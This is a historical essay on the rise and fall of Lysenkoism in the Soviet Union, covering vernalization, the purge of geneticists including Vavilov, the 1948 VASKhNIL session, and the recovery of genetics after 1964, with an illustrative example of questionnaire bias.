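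The botanist Nikolai Vavilov led the work. He thought crops and their wild relatives around the world carried useful traits, such as disease resistance, that breeders could combine. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, record that he travelled to about 50 countries, built a unique seed collection, and organised a network of breeding stations and a state system for testing new varieties. The English geneticist William Bateson, who visited in 1925, found 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Bateson thought the Soviet leaders regarded science as "the best of all propaganda", especially in its applications.

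In 1929 Vavilov became the first president of VASKhNIL, the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. He also directed the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad and the Academy of Sciences' first genetics institute, and he sat on the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest state body. More than 2,000 people attended a national congress on genetics and breeding in January 1929, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome.

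Vavilov's plan needed time because he wanted to collect and organise the diversity of the world's crops before using it for breeding. *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose* describes him as confident that he did not have to worry about deadlines, and attributes his fall to Stalin's impatience with plant breeders.

### What vernalization can do

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs weeks of cold before it will flower. If they sow it in spring, it grows leaves but little or no grain. Vernalization replaces the winter cold. Workers moisten the seeds so that they begin to grow, keep them cold for several weeks, and sow them in spring. This can save a crop where hard frost would kill young winter wheat. Some spring varieties ripen a few days earlier after the treatment, and may escape a summer drought. Breeders can also use it to make plants from different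 climates flower at the same time, and then cross them.

The treatment does not by itself raise a plant's yield, and its effect is not inherited, so the next generation of winter wheat needs cold again.

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, had studied by correspondence at the Kiev Agricultural Institute. In 1925 he went to a remote station in Azerbaijan, where he tried to grow peas through the winter ahead of the cotton crop. *Lysenko and Lysenkoism* (Sheehan, 1978) describes how a 1927 *Pravda* article made a sensation of his results and presented him as a "barefoot scientist". He then studied how cold affects cereals. Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied this without finding higher yields, and at the congress of January 1929 the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov, who knew this earlier work, overshadowed him.

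Lysenko added the claim that vernalization would greatly increase yields, and he came to believe that it could also turn a winter variety into a spring one by changing the plant's heredity. Geneticists already knew the second claim was false. He based the first on a modest experiment by his father, and TheCollector's *Trofim Lysenko* puts the plantings behind his claims at a few hectares.

The Ukrainian agriculture commissar, Aleksandr Shlikhter, nevertheless promoted vernalization as a remedy for poor harvests. On 11 November 1929 four specialists, including Maksimov, said in the national agricultural newspaper that the technique was promising but should be tested thoroughly before farms adopted it widely. Officials ignored the advice, and in 1931 the government ordered farms to use vernalization immediately.

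Lysenko also promised new varieties of wheat in two or three years, when the geneticists asked for four to five. At one generation a year, even the geneticists' estimate was optimistic. After a breeder crosses two varieties, the offspring carry mixed pairs of genes and do not breed true. Wheat fertilises itself, and each generation of self-fertilisation makes half of the remaining mixed pairs uniform, so an eighth of the pairs are still mixed after three such generations and about 3 per cent after five. The breeder must then multiply and test the seed.

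By 1935 vernalization had proved far too laborious for ordinary farms, and it sometimes did harm because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. According to Huxley's magazine article *Revelations in science*, it hardly raised yields, and farms had to sow twice as much seed. Yet the vernalized area grew from 2.1 million hectares in 1935 to 14 million in 1940, about an eighth of all cropland. Farms may have exaggerated these figures to satisfy their superiors, but the state was still asking for more vernalization.

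Lysenko still has defenders, including the biostatistician Lev Zhivotovsky. In *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko", 2014), he argues that the method worked on small plots under experienced specialists and failed on collective farms for technical reasons. If the storeroom was slightly too warm or the grain too wet, the seeds overheated or grew long sprouts that broke in the sowing machines. Different varieties needed different temperatures and periods of cold, and the country had too few trained staff to work these out locally. Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations in his wider defence of Lysenko. His explanation of the failure on farms is plausible, but it also confirms that the specialists who asked for tests in 1929 were right.

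### Evidence from questionnaires

According to the general-interest blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), Lysenko claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15 per cent, relying only on questionnaires filled in by farmers. The blog is weak evidence for the exact figure, but Sheehan's history supports the general picture. She finds that Lysenko habitually reported only successes and used very small samples, inaccurate records and almost no control groups (untreated plants grown alongside for comparison).

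An invented example shows how such a method can find a gain that does not exist. Suppose ten farms each sow one field with ordinary seed and another with vernalized seed, and vernalization has no effect. Every ordinary field yields 800 kilograms per hectare, and the yields of the vernalized fields differ from that only because of soil, rain and luck.

| Farm | Vernalized field (kg per hectare) | Difference from 800 | Returns the questionnaire? |
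|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | +25% | Yes |
| B | 960 | +20% | Yes |
| C | 920 | +15% | Yes |
| D | 880 | +10% | Yes |
| E | 840 | +5% | Yes |
| F | 760 | −5% | No |
| G | 720 | −10% | No |
| H | 680 | −15% | No |
| I | 640 | −20% | No |
| J | 600 | −25% | No |

The ten vernalized fields average 800 kilograms, so the true gain is zero. But the five farms that reply average 920 kilograms, a gain of 15 per cent. This can happen without anyone lying, because the chairman of a farm with a poor result may not reply, especially when a poor result could look like sabotage. If farms F and G also reply, the apparent gain is still nearly 9 per cent. Collecting more questionnaires would not help, because ten thousand farms with the same pattern of replies would produce the same 15 per cent.

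An experimenter avoids the error by choosing at random which fields get the treatment and counting every one. Lysenko rejected statistics, and Sheehan quotes him as saying, "I need only such people as will obtain the results I need."

The national harvest figures could not have shown that Lysenko was wrong. Merl, in *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity*, explains that from 1933 officials counted the "biological harvest", everything that ripened in the fields, instead of the grain that reached the barn. The figures therefore hid losses of 20 to 30 per cent of the crop, more than the gain Lysenko claimed.

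### Famine, class and accusation

From the winter of 1929–30, the government forced peasants into collective farms. According to Merl, grain and potato yields on the new large farms averaged about 15 per cent lower than on small peasant farms, tractors did not replace the horses that had died, and the state paid only about a fifth of what it cost to grow grain. About 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Experts who blamed the policy took great risks. Moisei Vol'f, who had helped design the first Five-Year Plan for agriculture and had warned publicly against hasty collectivisation, was arrested at the height of the famine and executed soon afterwards.

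Vernalization needed little machinery and no increase in the prices paid to peasants. It mostly needed labour, which collective farms hardly paid for. That probably made it attractive to officials who could not question collectivisation. After the famine, the Soviet agriculture commissar, Iakov Iakovlev, asked Vavilov to give Lysenko all possible help.

Lysenko's background also helped him, because the Party wanted to replace the old educated class with specialists from worker and peasant families. Siegelbaum notes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that Stalin and other leaders liked Lysenko's plain way of speaking. Geneticists were easy to ridicule because they did much of their work on fruit flies. In 1931 a newspaper printed an attack on Vavilov by one of his subordinates, who told him to stop collecting exotic plants and concentrate on those that farms could use directly.

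Isaak Prezent, a Party member who taught the "dialectics of nature" in Leningrad, gave Lysenko a philosophy. He had made ecology his first target in a campaign for a proletarian biology. In 1933 he visited a nature reserve with Lysenko to investigate its director, the ecologist Vladimir Stanchinskii, whom police arrested the next year. Borinskaya and colleagues say the partnership began in 1932, while Rispoli (2014), in *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism*, and others say 1934. Rispoli thinks Prezent influenced Lysenko more than the reverse, since before they met Lysenko had shown no interest in philosophy and had not openly opposed Mendel.

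Together they announced a new theory in 1935. They denied that genes exist and held that heredity is a property of the whole cell, which takes in conditions from its surroundings and passes on the result. According to the theory, farmers could "re-educate" plants by changing those conditions. They also claimed that grafting a shoot of one plant onto the root of another changes the heredity of both. They named the theory Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who died that year. Michurin had doubted that Mendel's laws applied to fruit trees, but he had no such theory and had begun to accept Mendel's work before his death.

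Lysenko and his supporters argued that genetics contradicted dialectical materialism. They said that a stable gene left no room for development, that an inner unit of heredity separated the organism from its environment, and that if mutations were random, people could not change nature on purpose.

Lysenko combined this philosophy with accusations, blaming enemies when vernalization gave disappointing results. In 1935, as Sheehan recounts, he told a congress of collective farmers that a class enemy was still a class enemy even if he was a scientist. Stalin called out from the audience, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo." That year the government removed Vavilov as president of VASKhNIL. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting of its presidium that the academy's leaders gave his work poor support. The state shot the new president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his two deputies soon afterwards.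 Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of VASKhNIL's 52 academicians on false charges, and in 1938 Lysenko became president.

The purge gave Lysenko vacant posts and frightened his critics, but it did not target only his opponents. The state also shot Iakovlev, who had promoted him, and Sheehan notes that some of the most defiant geneticists survived while others who had compromised did not.

Vavilov's case is easier to connect to Lysenko. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the head of government, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. Borinskaya and colleagues hold that this complaint prompted his arrest in 1940. A court sentenced him to death in 1941 for sabotage and spying. The authorities commuted the sentence, but he died of starvation in prison early in 1943. At his Institute of Plant Industry at least ten leading researchers were shot or died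 in prison, and twelve more spent years in prison or exile. Lysenko replaced Vavilov as director of the Institute of Genetics.

### Four explanations

In *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus*, the historian of biology Nils Roll-Hansen argues that Lysenko first won wide acceptance among scientists, and that most people in debates on science policy then accepted a "practice criterion", by which a theory counts as true if it works in practice. This made it seem reasonable for the state to step in when theorists did not deliver. *Why dogma into science won't go* (Times Higher Education, 2005), a review of Roll-Hansen's book, explains that Lysenko's early experiments were in line with the plant physiology of the time.

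Vavilov reported enthusiastically on Lysenko's work at the International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. In 1933 Prezent, who then worked in a government office for assisting scientists, asked specialists whether Lysenko deserved a prize, although no institute had nominated him. Vavilov recommended him warmly in a letter and called vernalization the major achievement of recent decades in plant physiology. Iakovlev's request may have influenced that letter, but it cannot explain the earlier report in Ithaca.

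The later record fits Roll-Hansen's account less well, since a state that really judged theories by their practical results would have turned to genetics. In a 1939 speech printed in *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940), Vavilov pointed out that American farmers had sown over 15 million acres with hybrid maize in 1938 and harvested two and a half million extra tons. Canadian breeders had stopped an epidemic of wheat rust by crossing species. Roll-Hansen's account still works if the test of practical results mattered mainly because it took the judgement away from scientists. Officials could then decide what counted as a result, and they accepted farm reports.

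In *The Lysenko Affair*, David Joravsky blames terror and "bossism", agricultural officials' habit of issuing orders and silencing experts. This explains why officials ordered mass vernalization against specialist advice and extended it after it had failed, which Roll-Hansen's account leaves open. A local official could show that he had carried out the order by reporting the number of hectares of vernalized wheat, whatever the harvest. In *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), Lukas Joos adds that the press did not make Lysenko's career, contrary to what many writers have assumed. It repeated the views of the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, which had its own motives for favouring him.

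Bossism does not explain why officials chose this remedy. In the same volume, Olga Elina compares Lysenko with Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky, who had earlier offered a similar remedy for Russia's food shortages without success. She uses the contrast to show how much Lysenko owed to the scientific community, a conclusion that supports Roll-Hansen's.

Nikolai Krementsov focuses on institutions. Lysenko acquired his own journal in 1932, a seat in VASKhNIL in 1935 and membership of the Academy of Sciences in 1939. After 1938 he used his position to put allies into key posts, and his theory began to enter textbooks. His opponents also looked for patrons, and in 1939 a group of geneticists wrote to Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues. Patronage explains why both sides gained and lost influence for more than ten years. It explains less well why the agriculture ministries first backed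 Lysenko, when he held no significant position.

The remaining explanation is Stalin's own opinions. He believed that organisms inherit acquired traits, and Borinskaya and colleagues think that Lysenko's emphasis on the environment also suited Stalin's plans for transforming nature and people. But foreign biologists who also believed in the inheritance of acquired traits did not rate Lysenko highly, so this belief alone cannot explain Stalin's support for him. The belief also did not lead Stalin to ban genetics in the 1930s.

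Scientists' goodwill and the demand for quick results seem to best explain Lysenko's rise up to about 1933, while official pressure and fear seem to better explain his survival after vernalization failed. Stalin's opinion became decisive only in 1947.

### Why doctrine did not settle the dispute before 1948

Around 1930 the official view favoured genetics, and Prezent was among those who argued that Lamarckism conflicted with Marxism. A few years later he used Marxism to argue the opposite. Vavilov also used official language, crediting Marxism and Leninism in a 1935 article, *Советское научное растениеводство* ("Soviet scientific plant growing"), with making science one of the foundations of socialist construction.

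In December 1936 VASKhNIL, the Soviet agricultural academy, held a week-long debate on genetics. Lysenko's side called genetics idealist, bourgeois and fascist. The geneticists replied that genes are material particles, so genetics was the more materialist theory. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist and communist working in the Soviet Union, accused the Lysenkoists of following Ernst Mach, the physicist whose philosophy Lenin had condemned. The academy made no ruling and gave genetics considerable new funds. But the Politburo postponed the International Congress of Genetics, due to meet in Moscow in August 1937, and the organisers moved it to Edinburgh.

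In October 1939 the editors of the main Party philosophy journal held another conference, at which 53 scientists spoke. Vavilov's chief complaint was about breeding methods. Breeders have to separate inherited differences from those caused by soil or weather, since a plant that is tall only because it grew in rich soil will not have tall offspring. Lysenko denied this distinction, and the agriculture commissariat was changing the methods of all its breeding stations accordingly. Vavilov objected that "no experimental data whatever" justified the change. When he blamed Lysenko's influence, Lysenko replied that he had been influential for only a year and Vavilov for more than twenty.

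Mark Mitin, the leading official philosopher, would not declare either side the winner. He praised Lysenko's practical work, mocked Prezent's philosophy and criticised the geneticists as well. When Lysenko quoted Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, Mitin replied that even the Marxist classics contained obsolete ideas. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov note that Lysenko also had to stop calling genetics a fascist science after Stalin made a pact with Hitler in August.

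Some genetics research continued after Vavilov's arrest. Geneticists still ran a few laboratories and university departments, and Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov's, went on breeding high-yielding wheat while Lysenko was in power. So doctrine could damage a theory's reputation without ending work on it. To end that work, the Party had to rule between two readings of Marxism, which it did not do until 1948.

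After the war the geneticists came close to recovering. Scientists had gained authority from radar and antibiotics, and the alliance with Britain and the United States had made foreign contacts respectable again. In 1945 the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak asked Western colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. They reviewed his work harshly, and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky translated one of his books so that American readers could judge it themselves. In December 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences opposed Lysenko's election to its presidium because of his poor scientific reputation. In 1947 the main Soviet philosophy journal published an article criticizing him.

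Borinskaya and colleagues doubt that the geneticists could have won, and two events in 1946–47 support their view. Another famine killed about 2 million people, so the government again needed a promise of grain and someone to blame. Then the Cold War made the geneticists' foreign friends a reason for suspicion. Late in 1946 Stalin had given Lysenko 200 grams of seed of branching wheat, whose ears fork and hold more grain. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed, but he promised to solve the problem in two or three years.

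On 27 October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin about branched wheat and asked for help against the geneticists, whose science he linked to eugenics and racism. Stalin replied four days later that he considered Michurin's approach to biology the only scientific one, adding, "The future belongs to Michurin." He promised the Party's support, and nine months later Lysenko opened the VASKhNIL session that condemned genetics.

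## The ban on genetics and its undoing, 1948–1965

In October 1947, Stalin wrote to Lysenko that the future belonged to Michurin. Four days earlier, Lysenko had reported disappointing results with branching wheat to him, according to the biologist Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003). The wheat produced 500 kilograms per hectare at the breeding institute in Odessa, half the regional average. Frost destroyed the whole crop near Omsk, and yields on plots around Moscow ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms.

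Stalin blamed the locations, replying that this was a southern wheat and that Lysenko should have tried it near Kiev or in western Ukraine, where it would get enough sun and moisture. In November Stalin sent copies of Lysenko's report to the whole Politburo.

Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. Medvedev puts the promise at 10,000 kilograms in 1948, with 100,000 hectares planted by 1951. Soviet farms at the time usually harvested 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, and 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions. The large ears that impressed Stalin form only when the plants stand far apart in rich soil. If each ear holds three times as much grain but the field has only a third as many ears, the harvest stays the same. The flour also contained too little gluten for bread.

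Stalin wanted such a wheat because the country needed grain, but that does not explain why he still trusted Lysenko after reading the results.

### A lecture and a complaint

Stalin's letter was private, so biologists went on criticising Lysenko in public. Lysenko gave them a new reason in November 1947, when he published a newspaper article denying that members of the same species compete. Darwin's theory depends on such competition, since natural selection works by some individuals leaving more offspring than others of their species. The evolutionary biologist Ivan Schmalhausen and three colleagues replied in the same newspaper, and critics spoke at conferences at Moscow University and the Academy of Sciences.

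On 10 April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the chemist who headed the science section of the Central Committee, gave Party propagandists a lecture on the dispute. He described it as a quarrel between two Soviet schools, each with achievements and excesses. He said Lysenko had done harm by suppressing other approaches. Zhdanov stressed that these were his personal opinions, but his father, Andrei Zhdanov, ranked second to Stalin in the Party, and Lysenko expected officials to treat the lecture as an instruction.

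Lysenko complained to Stalin on 17 April. When no answer came, he offered the agriculture minister his resignation as president of VASKhNIL. The Party leadership controlled that appointment, so the minister could not accept the resignation and the question went to the Politburo. At the end of May, according to a minister's diary that Medvedev quotes, Stalin told the Politburo that there was no room in the Party for personal opinions. He conceded that Lysenko had made mistakes and needed supervision, but would not let anyone destroy him as a scientist.

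In *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, Yuri Zhdanov (1948) blamed his inexperience and assured Stalin that he remained "an ardent Michurinist". He kept his post. His father lost influence to a rival, Georgy Malenkov, that July and died at the end of August. Medvedev thinks that Malenkov and the police chief Lavrentii Beria used the affair against the elder Zhdanov. Kojevnikov finds it difficult to tell whether the son's lecture weakened the father or the father's decline helped Lysenko.

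Andrei Zhdanov had prepared a Party directive on biology. Stalin decided instead to have Lysenko deliver a report to an audience of scientists. Kojevnikov sees this as the normal practice of the time, in which politicians worked behind the scenes and left a meeting of scholars to announce the result. But the Politburo added several of Lysenko's supporters to the academy beforehand.

### Stalin's edits

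On the evening of 27 July, Lysenko and Malenkov came to the Kremlin to collect the draft report. Stalin had worked through all 49 pages. Two historians found the marked copy in the Party archives in the early 1990s, and Medvedev describes what they published.

Stalin removed the word "Soviet" from the title of Lysenko's draft, "On the Situation in Soviet Biology", and deleted a section on the false foundations of bourgeois biology. Where Lysenko had written that all science is based on class, Stalin wrote a laugh in the margin and asked about mathematics and Darwin. He also replaced the word "bourgeois" throughout, changing a "bourgeois" world view to an "idealist" one and "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics".

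The change from "bourgeois" to "idealist" shifted the accusation from who had made a theory to what it claimed about nature. A Soviet geneticist accused of bourgeois science could point to a working-class family or a Party card, but neither helped against a charge of idealism. Medvedev thinks the American and British atomic bomb had persuaded Stalin that the quality of science does not depend on class. The change also allowed the state to keep using Western physics while condemning Western genetics.

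Stalin kept Lysenko's biological argument and strengthened it. He added that in the debates of the early twentieth century the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than their opponents, who had fallen into mysticism. He also asked why Lysenko had attacked Morgan but left out August Weismann, the German biologist who had argued that hereditary material is separate from the rest of the body, so changes during life cannot be inherited. Lysenko and his assistants quickly added twelve paragraphs against Weismann.

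These edits are the best evidence that Stalin's own view of heredity decided the outcome. If he had wanted only a Cold War campaign against the West, he would have had no reason to soften the anti-Western language or add a sentence on an old biological debate. Borinskaya and colleagues give more weight to the Cold War and the recent famine, but these explain the propaganda that followed better than his changes to the manuscript.

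### The session of 31 July–7 August 1948

About 700 people attended the session at the Ministry of Agriculture in Moscow, among them agronomists, livestock specialists, economists and operators of farm machinery. A deputy minister of agriculture chaired the session. Lysenko's report filled the first day, and on the second the participants visited his experimental station to see the branching wheat. The organisers had prepared quickly and told few of Lysenko's critics about the meeting. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport heard of it by chance and struggled to get into the building.

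Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Anton Zhebrak, who had appealed to Western colleagues in 1945, warned that a ban would damage agriculture. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed to the millions of hectares sown with wheat and rye varieties that geneticists had bred. Rapoport described chemicals that cause mutations, which could give breeders more variation to select from, and predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are. He also answered the charge that geneticists opposed Darwin by accusing Lysenko of the same, since Lysenko's Lamarckism did not fit natural selection. Lysenko's supporters called the geneticists "fly breeders" and enemies of the people's science.

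The eight were not yet defying the Party, since nobody had announced its position. *Pravda* printed Lysenko's report on 4 August, which gave them a strong hint. In his closing remarks, Lysenko declared that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it", and the audience rose to applaud. According to Medvedev, the committee had neither examined nor approved it, and Stalin had told Lysenko to make the claim. Kojevnikov explains the delay as a test of whether Lysenko could win the meeting without the announcement.

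In the same remarks (Lysenko 1948, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*), Lysenko offered his best experimental evidence. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii had doubted that grafting could produce hybrids, so Lysenko showed him tomatoes. He had grafted a shoot from a variety with divided leaves and yellow fruit onto a plant with potato-like leaves and red fruit. Most seeds from the potato-leaved plant produced plants like it, but six seedlings had divided leaves, and several of these bore yellow fruit.

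Zhukovskii suspected that insects or wind had crossed the two varieties. Lysenko replied that such a cross always gives red fruit in the first generation, so the yellow fruit ruled it out. He was right about the cross, and his argument relied on Mendel's rule of dominant traits. But a seed of the grafted variety would also grow into a plant with divided leaves and yellow fruit, so a few seeds in the wrong bag would have produced his result. He assured the audience that the work was pure, but he described no precaution against such a mix-up and did not say how many plants he had grown.

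Lysenko also objected that genetics was built on chance, since mutations arise and sex cells meet at random. He argued that such a science left farmers to wait for luck. When the statistician Vasilii Nemchinov said he found the chromosome theory easy to understand, Lysenko joked that a statistician naturally would, and the audience laughed.

Three of the eight recanted at once, and all the others except Rapoport did so later. The Party expelled Rapoport, and he could not return to science for about ten years. Zhukovskii told his student Medvedev that he had made a "Brest-Litovsk peace" with Lysenko, referring to the 1918 treaty in which Lenin's government gave up a great deal of territory to survive.

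### How the verdict became a research agenda

The Central Committee's Secretariat began replacing the heads of leading institutions on 9 August. A supporter of Lysenko replaced Nemchinov as director of the Timiriazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, and Lysenko himself took over its department of genetics and breeding. Isaak Prezent became head of biology at Moscow University and also received a department in Leningrad.

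On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and to rebuild their teaching and research around the approved doctrine. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. Laboratories lost mutant strains that researchers had bred over many years and could not recreate from written notes. By the end of the month the state had printed 200,000 copies of the session's proceedings.

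The Academy of Sciences met from 24 to 26 August. According to its Presidium's *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the Academy's leaders admitted that they had directed its biological institutes badly and supported a "formal-genetic pseudo-science". They closed laboratories, removed senior biologists and ordered new research plans. They also obliged biologists to fight "servility to foreign pseudo-science", which brought back some of the anti-Western tone that Stalin had cut from Lysenko's report. Time's *Dear Teacher* (1948) quotes a letter to Stalin in which the academicians rejected the idea that people cannot guide nature by controlling its conditions.

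Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, publicly promised to eliminate the science for which his brother Nikolai had died. In his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." His compromise let the Academy carry out its own purge, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

In the autumn of 1948, officials dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Borinskaya and colleagues take this figure from the geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He estimated that several thousand people in all were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions. Kojevnikov, working from Party and ministry records, counts more than a hundred professors and a dozen directors, so the figure of 127 is at least of the right order of magnitude. Strunnikov's larger estimate includes people who only lost rank, so it doesn't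 show how many left biology. Among those affected, the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, the ethologist Aleksandr Promptov and the mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii killed themselves.

Plant breeders could adapt more easily, because they could keep their methods and change their vocabulary. At the session, Pavel Luk'ianenko credited Michurinist biology with a rust-resistant wheat that he had bred by genetic methods. For breeders like him, the ban mostly restricted what they could say in public. Researchers who studied genes directly could not disguise their work this way.

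The verdict also encouraged projects that assumed people could make living things adapt to new conditions. In October 1948 the government announced the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature, a thirty-year scheme to plant forest belts across the dry southern steppe. Stalin hoped that oaks and other trees from moister regions would adjust if foresters grew them there from seed. Medvedev notes that no earlier trials supported this and that the villages had very few healthy young men left to do the planting. Officials abandoned the steppe planting after Stalin's death.

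### Cells from "living matter"

Olga Lepeshinskaya, an old Bolshevik who had known Lenin in exile, made bolder claims than Lysenko. She said she had seen cells form from shapeless "living matter", such as egg yolk. Biologists had held since the 1850s that every cell comes from another cell. The German pathologist Rudolf Virchow had made this principle famous, and she attacked him as an idealist.

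Much of her evidence came from microscope slides, which show dead, stained cells. She had to decide which slides showed earlier stages and which showed later ones, and a cell that is breaking up can look like one that is forming. To test the claim, researchers would have had to follow the same material over time and make sure it contained no cells at the start.

Lepeshinskaya's theory appealed to people who hoped to delay old age, since a body that could make new cells from living matter might keep renewing itself. She recommended baking soda baths for staying young. Like Bogomolets's serum, the baths never had a proper trial.

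In 1950, speakers at sessions of the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences praised Olga Lepeshinskaya's experiments, and she received a Stalin Prize. They also praised Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed to have turned viruses into bacteria and bacteria into viruses and antibiotics. The purge of 1948 had removed many of the people best able to object, and those who remained knew they could be punished for objecting.

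Borinskaya and colleagues believe that Party ideologists chose a "Lysenko" for each discipline as the only holder of true knowledge. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, thinks biology was less typical than its fame suggests, because the Party's interventions in other fields had less clear-cut results. Linguistics returned to internationally accepted theory in 1950, which counts against a single plan for every field. Physics never had a session like the one on biology in 1948, for reasons connected with the atomic bomb.

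### How the ban weakened

In 1950 Stalin wrote in his article on linguistics that no science can flourish "without a battle of opinions", a line that Lysenko's critics could quote. By then scientists were writing to the Central Committee about the results of Lysenko's methods. Pollock found that officials collected many of these letters in a folder for a Secretariat meeting in August 1952.

Prezent, who was Jewish, had already lost his posts and his Party membership in 1951. Pollock connects this with the campaign against "cosmopolitans", which was aimed mostly at Jews, and does not read it as a retreat from the decisions of 1948.

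Late in 1952, with Stalin's permission, the country's main botanical journal published two articles against Lysenko's theory that one species could change directly into another. Nikolai Turbin, who wrote one of them, had replaced a dismissed geneticist at Leningrad University in 1948. The articles ended Lysenko's immunity from criticism, but genetics remained banned.

Stalin died in March 1953. Weeks later, James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA, which showed how a molecule could carry and copy hereditary information. Lysenko's denial that genes exist now looked absurd even to people outside biology. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the Party leadership to end his control of the field. Three biologists wrote it and collected the signatures, but the signatures that officials found hardest to ignore were those of physicists, including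 Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, who later won Nobel Prizes, and Yulii Khariton, a leader of the nuclear weapons programme.

Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL soon afterwards. In Leningrad, Mikhail Navashin had resumed lecturing on genetics in 1955. In 1956 and 1957 the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes, where Lysenko's allies had no control over appointments. These institutes also had a practical reason to employ geneticists, because radiation causes mutations. A separate Institute of Cytology and Genetics opened in Novosibirsk.

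Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Party after Stalin, slowed this recovery. He needed quick gains in agriculture, and Lysenko, who stayed on as his personal adviser, kept promising them. Khrushchev did not share Stalin's interest in theories of heredity. Medvedev attributes his support for Lysenko to impulsiveness, while Pollock sees it as an attempt to restore the Party's authority over science as scientists in other fields were gaining independence. In the summer of 1964, after academicians refused to elect one of Lysenko's allies, Khrushchev threatened to break up the Academy of Sciences.

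The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and Lysenko lost his protector. Genetics returned to the school curriculum. Marxism-Leninism remained the state doctrine, so the timing suggests that the ban ended because Lysenko lost his patron, not because the ideology changed. Genetics could recover so quickly because physicists had sheltered genetics laboratories for eight years and Mikhail Lobashev had published a genetics textbook in 1963, the first since the August 1948 session.

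The state never fully removed the people who had carried out the ban. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. Lysenko's followers kept many chairs in agricultural colleges, and an unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

### Counting the damage

The best-documented losses within biology include the dismissals, the destroyed strains, fifteen years without a new genetics textbook, and the students who learned the subject from Lysenko's followers. Borinskaya and colleagues consider the lag of Russian biology the main consequence of the session. Soviet researchers were working by the standards of half a century earlier while colleagues abroad founded molecular biology. Lack of contact with foreign scientists, which affected every Soviet science, widened the gap, so the ban cannot account for all of it.

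Lysenko's effect on harvests is much harder to assess. Collectivisation had already cut yields, the war killed or disabled much of the rural workforce, and drought struck in several years. The famine of 1946–47 came before the ban. Because poor harvests had helped to put Lysenko in power, low yields under his influence do not by themselves show that he caused them.

The government banned genetics across the whole country at once, so no Soviet region can serve as a comparison for measuring the ban's effect on harvests. The Soviet Union's allies allow a rougher comparison, because most of them had to teach Michurinist biology and some gave it up sooner than others. East German biologists largely ignored it. Hungarian scientists began to criticise it in 1953, and the Polish press stopped promoting it after 1956, while in Romania it survived until the mid-1960s. China also adopted it and persecuted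 geneticists. But these countries differed in other ways that affected harvests, such as how much land remained in private hands.

Breeders such as Luk'ianenko, who continued to use genetics under another name, probably limited the damage to crops. Even without the ban, better varieties would have raised yields only on farms with the fertiliser and equipment they required. Lysenko's own recommendations did more direct harm by wasting seed, labour and years, but the loss cannot be estimated because nobody kept untreated fields for comparison.

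### Lysenko's new defenders

Since the early 2000s, several Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. In 2014 Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable breeder who had studied under him, published *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies*, whose title recalls Lysenko's 1948 report. Kononkov credits Lysenko with saving the country from famine and calls geneticists national traitors. Borinskaya and colleagues report that the book received state money through a Ministry of Culture programme, while the historian Loren Graham (2016), in *Epigenetics and Russia*, names a different state funder, the Federal Agency on the Press and Mass Communication.

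Two established biologists defended Lysenko more moderately. Lev Zhivotovsky, in *The Unknown Lysenko*, calls him a pioneer of epigenetics and says that geneticists contributed to their own defeat in 1948. The entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin admits that the 1948 session was destructive but blames Party ideologists, Anglo-American scientists and the US State Department.

Some of Lysenko's defenders now present him as an Orthodox believer who used Marxist phrases only because he had to, and describe his Western opponents as atheists and Marxists. Graham points out that they ignore his many statements in support of Marxism. A school biology textbook published by a leading Orthodox monastery in 2012 makes a related argument. According to MIT Technology Review's *When Biology Meets Ideology*, the book rejects Darwinism as a product of British capitalism and praises the inheritance of acquired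 characteristics, citing epigenetics.

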